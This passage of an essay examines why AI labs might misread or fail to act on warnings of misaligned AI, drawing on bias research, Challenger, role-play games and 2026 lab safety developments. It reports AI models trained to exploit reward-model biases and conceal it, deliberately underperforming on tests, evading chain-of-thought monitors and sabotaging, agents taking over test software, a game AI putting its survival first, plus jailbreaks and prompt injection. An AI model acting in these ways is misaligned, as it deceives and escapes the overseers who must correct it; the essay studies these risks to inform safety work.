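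Auditors are a better comparison for a safety team, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined that an outside investor had. These clients were imaginary, and a real one with years of fees to offer would presumably have more influence.

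To see whether participants knew they were shading their answers, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared their public statements with private judgements that they had clear incentives to make objectively. The private judgements were biased too, so the participants apparently believed them. Writing about real auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far it has gone.

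If lab executives are like these participants, *AI 2027* is right that they would be easily reassured but probably wrong to portray a CEO who "feigns neutrality". A CEO who had talked himself into believing in the compromise would be more typical, and harder to catch because he would pass any test of sincerity.

The result may not carry over to safety researchers. Many of them chose the job because they were worried about AI, which could push their judgement the other way, whereas few auditors chose theirs because they feared accounting fraud. A cheap, direct test would be to show lab staff the same ambiguous transcript of a model's behaviour, tell half of them that it came from their own company's model and the rest that it came from a rival's, and ask how alarming it was.

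### Are clever people worse?

Some readers of this research go further and conclude that intelligence makes the problem worse, because clever people are better at finding excuses. The best-known evidence comes from Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who showed about 1,100 American adults a table of made-up results. For some, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, since 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Someone who notices only that 223 is the biggest number could easily conclude that the cream works.

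People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns affects crime. The numerate ones did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan's group called this "motivated numeracy". If it were true in general, highly numerate engineers would be especially prone to misreading unwelcome test results.

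The finding probably doesn't hold generally. Attempts to repeat it have had mixed results, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The original result also has a more innocent explanation, similar to the one that critics of earlier research on motivated reasoning offered in the 1970s. Somebody who already has good reason to believe that gun bans do or don't work may sensibly recheck a table that contradicts that belief and accept one that supports it.

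So there isn't good evidence that cleverness makes lab staff more prone to fooling themselves. The failed replications don't suggest that cleverness protects them either. The experiments on roles are unaffected by those failures because they didn't depend on ability.

### Lucky escapes

Near misses, like wishful thinking, can lead people to misread warnings. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, restrict the term "near miss", which in everyday speech can mean any narrow escape, to good outcomes that depended on chance. People who have had such an escape have learned both that the danger is real and that nothing happened, but they seem to draw mostly on the fact that nothing happened.

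Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near-misses as successes and so feel safer. In one of their experiments, business students, NASA staff and contractors read about Chris, a fictional manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris skipped a review and didn't investigate a possible design flaw. Each reader saw one of three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could keep transmitting because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Chris made the same decisions in all three versions, but readers rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and worse after the loss.

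Another experiment asked people whether to keep driving an imaginary Mars rover through dangerous weather. In Dillon and Tinsley's materials, everyone saw data on how often the equipment failed, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on. The paragraph didn't change the failure data, so the danger must have felt smaller to them than the data showed.

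The people who judged Chris included staff from NASA, which had lost two shuttles, so experience didn't obviously help. But AI labs don't know the failure rates for misaligned AI. When the odds are unknown, a month without a disaster is some evidence of safety, so a manager can reasonably feel a little safer afterwards, but not much safer. It is also a mistake to ignore what the escape revealed, as OpenAI arguably did in July 2026 when it repaired the software its agents had taken over and restarted the test.

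Tinsley and her co-authors found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more precautions if they see it as one that almost happened. An executive's reaction may therefore depend on the wording of the incident report. In a later article, Tinsley accepts that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame for failures to learn from near misses, but says more basic psychology also contributes. A takeover story could therefore show leaders growing complacent after a few harmless scares without portraying them as unusual people.

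### Searching a model for a hidden goal

All of this assumes there is a warning to misread. In many of the stories, the AI hides the evidence, and a group at Anthropic has tested how well researchers can find such evidence.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it within three days. To create the aim, they used the fact that the automated scorers companies use to rate a model's answers during training can have odd biases. The researchers wrote documents describing dozens of these biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on them. Then they trained it to exploit some of the biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting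 high scores, even when this made its answers worse for the user.

Three of the teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Another team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would, and it failed. Because only one team was in that position, we can't tell whether it failed for lack of access or lack of skill. Access is the obvious guess, because the training data included documents describing the preferences that the model was exploiting.

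This is encouraging about lab staff, who have the kind of access the successful teams had, but less so about outside evaluators, who often lack it. In *AI 2027*, the outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release.

But the teams had advantages that OpenBrain's researchers lack. They knew there was something to find, so they could keep looking until they found it, while a real safety team has to decide when to stop without knowing whether anything is there. The model was also much less capable than the people examining it. It had learned to keep one secret, but it wasn't planning how to evade the investigation.

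Later in 2025, Anthropic built AI agents to audit the same model, and they were less successful. A single agent identified the hidden aim in about 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so in 42%. Even a low success rate is useful because agents can run thousands of such audits, but a company that had replaced its human auditors with one of these agents would usually have missed the problem.

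The UK AI Security Institute then ran a game closer to the real problem, in which the auditors didn't know whether a given model was hiding anything. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Another team tried to work out which, but couldn't do so reliably because a deliberately weak model could imitate one that really was weak. Training a deliberately weak model on a correct demonstration recovered its hidden ability, but harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method produced false alarms.

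In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team fails in much the same way in the spring of 2027, when it tries its methods on models it has deliberately misaligned. This portrayal of the researchers is fair. Even careful researchers could miss a scheming AI, because careful people with similar tools already miss simpler ones.

### Playing the executives

Experiments on single judgements leave out rivals, deadlines and governments. Role-playing exercises include them, but other people play the executives.

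The largest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI grows more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8–12 players. The teams typically include the United States, China and a company from each. They choose their moves without seeing each other's, and some moves are secret. Near the end, one or more teams can usually deploy an AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then helps decide whether that AI is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

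In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such an AI the option to wait. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. If we treat 40 of the games as independent trials, the true rate of such delays is probably below about 7%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one 95% of the time.

The players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge, and in at least 10 most of the players worked in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. But players acting as companies tended to tell governments that safety was important and then neglect it internally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the AI firms usually came across as less responsible than either government, especially towards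 the end.

This result gives *AI 2027* only limited support, because the game did not leave players free to behave otherwise. Its designers built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first. It also has victory conditions and a last turn. Unlike a real chief executive, who still has a company after waiting a month, a team that delays deployment on the last turn gives up its chance of winning and gains nothing, because there is no later turn in which to use the safety research.

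Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic", which is a judgement about real developers. They also say almost every game had at least one actor who championed safety, though they can't tell whether that came from the role or the player's own opinions.

The main weakness of the evidence is that players' motives are unclear. When a safety-minded player deploys a dangerous AI, competition may have overwhelmed her good intentions, in which case it might do the same to a real executive. Or she may only be acting out her idea of an executive, as may have happened in the exercises behind *AI 2027*. Only four of the games were for groups from AI companies, and even those players may not have been executives. Players' portrayals can also be quite limited. For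 example, Americans who had been playing a president from one party found it hard to switch to playing one from the other.

The facilitators' impressions have limits too. Three of the paper's four authors helped create the game, ran it and reported what they remembered, and they filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge this. The finding that nobody delayed is hard to misremember, but I put less weight on claims that something happened "often" or "usually".

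Daniel Kokotajlo's group runs a shorter exercise that begins in April 2027 of its own scenario, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group has run it more than 30 times, with 8–14 people at a time. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The group reports that most runs end with superintelligence, but not how often players slow down. Including lab researchers should make the portrayal of lab staff better informed, though they might be asked to play other roles, such as the President.

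Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, played the AI in a crisis simulation. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he explains that he began by rolling dice to find out what his character wanted. The dice gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The exercise can show what the other players do when they don't know what he rolled, but not how likely misalignment is, since the dice decided that.

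Players sometimes err towards suspicion, too. In one game, the American AI was on humanity's side, but whenever the other players tried to find out what it could do, it declared that it was holding back. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. People who come to an exercise about AI takeover expect a treacherous AI, and they can misread a harmless one.

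Changing a single role can also change the ending. In one game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about takeover, and it led an international pause that let the humans win easily. The AIs won easily in another game, where China had those qualities instead and everyone else behaved as the players expected. This is a small version of the test of replacing careless staff with careful ones. It suggests that the result depends heavily on whether the careful people can stop the leader, though each variant was played only once.

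### The night before Challenger

Real organisations have also had to decide overnight whether to believe their engineers. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA in a teleconference that cold could stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. The shuttle Challenger launched the next day and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. The cold had stiffened the O-rings in one joint, and hot gas had burned through it.

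Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. On that flight, gas had leaked past an O-ring. NASA's experts challenged them because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol asked for a short break to confer in private, during which one of its senior managers told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers had already convinced the second manager of the danger, according to the Online Ethics Center, but he reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management. Thiokol then recommended launching.

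NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together". The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that the head of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters added that the "reporting chain" hadn't required him to tell the top launch officials about the dispute.

The data would have made a stronger case if anybody had looked at all of it. The argument that night was mostly about flights with O-ring damage, which had happened at a wide range of temperatures. The statistician Edward Tufte pointed out that the undamaged flights matter just as much. Of the 24 earlier flights, all four below 65°F had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers,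 and several co-authors later objected that Tufte was being unfair, because the engineers didn't have all those temperatures at hand.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch "flawed", but found that the people who made it didn't know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition, and very probably wouldn't have launched if they had. It was much harder on the managers below them. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the centre, summarises the Commission's view that these managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. In the popular version of the story, managers knew about the danger and gambled because NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule. But a manager who should have known about the danger and didn't may have been sincere.

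The sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected that NASA's managers had made "amoral" calculations before the Challenger disaster, as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) describes a calculation as amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it and intentional wrongdoing or harm results. After years in the archives, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the problem was what they had come to regard as normal.

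She calls this the normalization of deviance. A flight came back with O-ring damage that the design didn't allow for. Engineers and managers recognised it as a possible danger, investigated, found a fix or an explanation, formally accepted the remaining risk and flew again. The next time they found damage, they went through the same steps, but compared it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. If each review allows 10% more damage than the last, after 24 reviews the organisation tolerates almost ten times as much as it did at the start (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8), and nobody remembers making a reckless decision.

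By the time of the teleconference, the Marshall managers had years of signed documents, many of them from Thiokol, stating that the joint was an acceptable risk. Now, the night before a flight, Thiokol wanted to forbid launches below 53°F on the basis of a few charts. Asking for better evidence would have seemed like good engineering. But the request meant the engineers had to prove the launch was dangerous, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. OpenBrain puts the burden of proof on "naysayers" in the same way.

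Luck made it worse, because the shuttle kept coming back and each return counted as a success. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at around 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.99²⁴). Those flights therefore multiplied the odds in favour of the managers' figure by only about 1.3, which made them very weak evidence, however reassuring they felt.

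Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, complained that Vaughan had put culture in the place of power. Somebody decided the launch schedule, Thiokol depended on NASA for contracts, and the remark about hats wasn't a subtle cultural process. Vaughan's account also doesn't fit Boisjoly, who wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering about the joint in July 1985, six months before the accident, so the danger hadn't become normal to him. In her favour, Thiokol continued to approve launches after his memo, which suggests that one worried engineer doesn't stop an organisation from coming to treat a danger as normal.

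I think the two accounts are compatible. Years of drift can explain why NASA's Marshall managers found the warning unconvincing, which is a failure of belief in the terms used for the takeover stories. Pressure can explain why a Thiokol manager who did find it convincing voted to launch anyway, which is a failure of action. Both failures happened on the same telephone call. The news also never reached the people at the top, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

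One accident can't show how often organisations misread warnings. Historians study Challenger because it exploded, and an organisation that took similar risks without an accident would not have attracted such attention. NASA also had an advantage over an AI lab because it could recover the boosters and examine the damaged seals. A lab that suspects a model has a hidden goal may have no comparable evidence to show.

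Some writers already apply Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI system follows them. The weakness is well known in the field, but companies keep connecting their systems to more private data because no attack has yet done enough harm to make headlines. Willison had wondered whether anybody would care about the problem before such an attack happened.

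Prompt injection is a long way from takeover, and companies may be right that the benefits have been worth the risk so far. But their acceptance of that risk is close to what Max Harms expects of AI labs, where alarms go off so often without consequences that the people in charge stop paying attention. It also suggests checking a lab's records to see how it decides that a model's misbehaviour is acceptable. The lab can compare the behaviour with the standard it set before it had a model to sell, or with whatever it tolerated in the previous model. A company that always makes the second comparison could end up far from its original standard, even if each decision looks sensible in the minutes.

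## Which interventions follow if the AI, the individual or the institution is at fault

Comparing a model's behaviour with the lab's original standard helps if managers have let their standards slip. It does little if the model behaves perfectly when watched, or if the company already knows its model is dangerous but thinks it has to continue. The best remedy depends on whether labs usually fail to get evidence of danger, to believe it or to act on it. Companies, governments and campaigners have been working on all three problems since the summer of 2026, and most of that work is unfinished as of December.

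### If the AI hides the evidence

The case for blaming deception is that everyone else has to judge the model by what they can see. Even careful staff under no competitive pressure would approve a model that had passed every test by deception. The false results would also give honest people a good reason to argue for going ahead. The problem seems likely to get worse, because models are getting better at recognising tests while managers presumably stay about as biased as before. In the Sable story, hardly anything besides the deception has to go wrong once training starts.

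If the AI is at fault, labs should focus on finding hidden goals and keeping models' reasoning readable. Current models usually work through hard problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model is "monitorable" if people or software can reliably detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing it down.

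OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes a blunter description from the model's safety documentation, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

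OpenAI also gave some reassuring evidence. Most of these results come from tests in which Astra was told to hide. The company found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and in other tests it broke security rules less often than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often.

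But lower monitorability makes the smaller number of flags harder to interpret. Suppose that Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. The number of flags would halve although the behaviour hadn't improved. The real drop in detection may be much smaller, since monitors can look at actions as well as reasoning, and Astra may well behave better than Sol. Still, OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

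Some interventions aimed at the AI already exist. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The detectors add an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models they monitor. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in the wider monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two nonprofits, whose review ended in August, that it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

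Readable reasoning is harder to protect because it depends partly on how companies design their products. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of a network several times before the model writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the method until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

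OpenAI's research leaders have since agreed that the industry needs a common commitment. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reported that OpenAI wanted monitorability to be the first of a series of checks for all leading labs. The proposal didn't specify the threshold or what a lab would have to do to pass, so labs can't yet be judged against it.

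Even excellent detection achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. In *AI 2027*, probes correctly detect Agent-4's thoughts about takeover, but in the race ending the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a milder real case. In six hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, and the company had no obligation to listen to it. OpenAI did respond to the finding, but it alone decided whether its response was good enough.

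### If people explain the evidence away

Most warnings will probably be ambiguous, so a lot will depend on who interprets them. In the experiments on bias, people favoured their own side without realising it, even when they were paid to be accurate. If executives do the same, they will dismiss the extra warnings from a better detector as false alarms. They also won't use the freedom to pause, because they will sincerely see no reason to. This explanation doesn't require a brilliant AI or a ruthless company, so the problem could exist at every lab.

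Asking people to be less biased probably won't help much if they already think they are being fair. It may be more effective to set the criteria for stopping before anyone knows whether the results will be inconvenient. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms works this way. It covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, as well as tests in which those models use tools.

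Safety cases apply the same idea to a whole training run or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, which is the reverse of OpenBrain's attitude.

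On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because AI systems behave in new ways at each level of capability.

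Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its argument, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent risk estimate. The training team has to reply. Then a group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company is also supposed to have a plan for pausing every run that relied on the argument if a later discovery might invalidate it. Safety counts in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for the run.

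In *AI 2027*, four of the ten committee members vote against continuing to use Agent-4 and lose. If each member had held a veto, one vote against would have been enough to stop its use. A dissenting report matters too, because a safety case alone could make motivated reasoning harder to spot. An engineer who already wants to proceed, and has to write a hundred pages explaining why it is safe, may produce a more convincing argument for what she wants to believe.

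By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as an existing practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is a lot of progress in seven weeks, though outsiders can't yet judge how good the arguments are. The dissenting report's author also works for OpenAI and may own part of it.

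A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI plans to revise the framework that defines its danger levels. Revising a threshold can be reasonable, because the first ones were largely guesses, but it is more suspicious when a model is about to cross it. A company could reduce the suspicion by promising to apply weaker rules only to models it hasn't started training, and to let people who don't profit from a model decide whether it has crossed the threshold. Everyone would know if the company broke that promise.

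### If the company can't afford to act

Institutional incentives can explain behaviour that the other two explanations can't. More than a thousand lab employees publicly warned in July that AI research might outrun human control, and many of them continued to build more capable models even though they had evidence and believed it. OpenAI describes its own position similarly in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, arguing that global standards could solve "collective action problems", in which each party would be better off if all held back but loses by holding back alone.

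Companies have even asked governments to impose rules on them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compulsory outside testing for four dangers, including loss of control, and an agency that could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. A company might ask for regulation because it expects to help write it, or because it is afraid to slow down alone.

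Whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a company to ignore a warning. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside their company. It doesn't clearly protect informal conversations with a nonprofit, which were roughly the issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post).

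OpenAI replied that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whoever is right, the same conversation can be both a safety warning and a breach of confidentiality. The law would help more if it listed the outside groups that staff may talk to and required companies to give written reasons when they dismiss someone for talking to one.

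Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab for weeks or months and then publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit them, and Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and some need approval to publish.

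Six people may be too few, even with extensive access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, which may bias him towards thinking companies need more of them, but anyone who has joined a large organisation will recognise the difficulty of keeping up.

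Sam Altman had said that OpenAI's evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how AI models behave or how they work internally. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
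- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

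These projects are useful, but they don't amount to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which an outsider worried about institutional incentives would most want to know.

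OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If the accord did lead to these agreements, a voluntary promise can have some effect. But a company that has made two voluntary promises can choose to keep the easier one, and Mowshowitz notices that OpenAI cited the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

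Governments can also make carelessness more expensive. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents show a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The case will probably take a long time. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, which would be too late if *AI 2027* had the dates right, because the committee in that scenario votes on Agent-4 in October 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a whole day to greet another.

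The most ambitious remedy is a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. Each country would verify that the other was slowing down, and companies would reveal everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience is "probably not going to listen". Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress have already criticised the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

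In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) explain how governments might verify a stricter agreement. It would limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips and check how they were used, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think this would be technically sufficient today, but that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist yet. No government has adopted either plan.

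A verified slowdown would also test what executives really believe. OpenBrain's leaders turn down a pause with China in the race ending of *AI 2027*. If a real company refused a verified offer like this, it could no longer say that its rivals left it no choice.

Rules can arrive late, or the companies they are meant to restrain can shape them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and NDTV reports that both also sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory regulation, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the international standards OpenAI proposes would not include licensing, compulsory testing before release or approval of models. Those standards might still be useful, since each country could write them into its own laws.

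Even careful staff and regulators need evidence of which models are dangerous. An agency with the power to withdraw dangerous models can't use that power well if those models all pass its tests. A limit on computing power is a partial exception, because inspectors can count chips without knowing a model's goals. But the limit also stops models that would have been safe.

### An example with invented numbers

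Suppose a lab is training a dangerous model. Evidence of the danger appears with probability 0.6, the people in charge believe it with probability 0.7, and the company then acts on it with probability 0.3. The figures are invented.

| What changes | Calculation | Chance that the lab stops the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.126 |
| Evidence appears more often | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.189 |
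| Belief becomes certain | 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| The company acts twice as often | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.252 |

Acting more often helps most because action is the weakest step. Even a detector that always worked would only raise the chance to 0.21. But somebody who finds the Sable story convincing might put the three probabilities at 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The lab would then stop the danger about 3% of the time. Making action certain would barely change that, while doubling the chance of evidence would double it. So people can agree on the arithmetic and still want to spend the money on different things. They might also choose a less effective remedy because it is cheaper. Better detectors, for example, would probably cost less than a treaty.

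### Why the three probabilities move together

Multiplying the figures is correct as long as each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded. The mistake in the table is the assumption that a remedy changes only one figure. Race pressure makes a company less willing to act, but it also leads the company to test less and perhaps to choose an efficient design that is harder to monitor. It also gives managers a reason to hope that an alarm is false.

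If a slowdown relieved that pressure, all three figures might rise. Suppose action rises from 0.3 to 0.6 as before, evidence from 0.6 to 0.7 and belief from 0.7 to 0.8. The chance of stopping the danger would then be 0.336, well above the 0.252 in the table.

Better detection could have the opposite side effect. New detectors may mostly pick up faint signs, which are easy to explain away. If the chance of finding evidence rises to 0.9 but the chance that people believe it falls to 0.5, the overall chance is 0.135, hardly better than doing nothing. If unmistakable evidence appeared no more often than before, but people believed it 95% of the time and the company then acted 60% of the time, the overall chance would rise to 0.342 without any change in the law. Such evidence might also persuade rivals and governments, so that one company would lose less by stopping.

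Besides affecting the evidence, the AI can affect what people believe, as Agent-3 does when it agrees with OpenBrain's staff. A lab that uses its own models to review safety cases could have the same problem.

The weak steps may also all be at one company. One lab might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for the three steps, and another 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, but the first lab stops a dangerous model about 40% of the time and the second 1.5% of the time. If both are training dangerous models, and one failure is enough for a takeover, the chance that both stop is about 0.6%. Making the careful lab perfect would only raise this to 1.5%. Voluntary remedies are therefore less effective, because the labs that adopt them are probably the ones that need them least.

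### What blame does to readers

Some readers of takeover stories work at AI companies or might soon, so how a story portrays lab staff could affect what happens at those companies. There seems to be no direct research on this, and the few relevant cases are inconclusive.

A story that treats lab staff with contempt might lose readers like the three researchers OpenAI fired. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, one commentator says they pushed the company to do better but also defended it when they thought outside criticism was unfair or overblown. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. A reader like him would probably accept a story in which executives overrule their safety team, but might stop reading one in which everybody at the lab is a fool, because he would know it was wrong about his colleagues.

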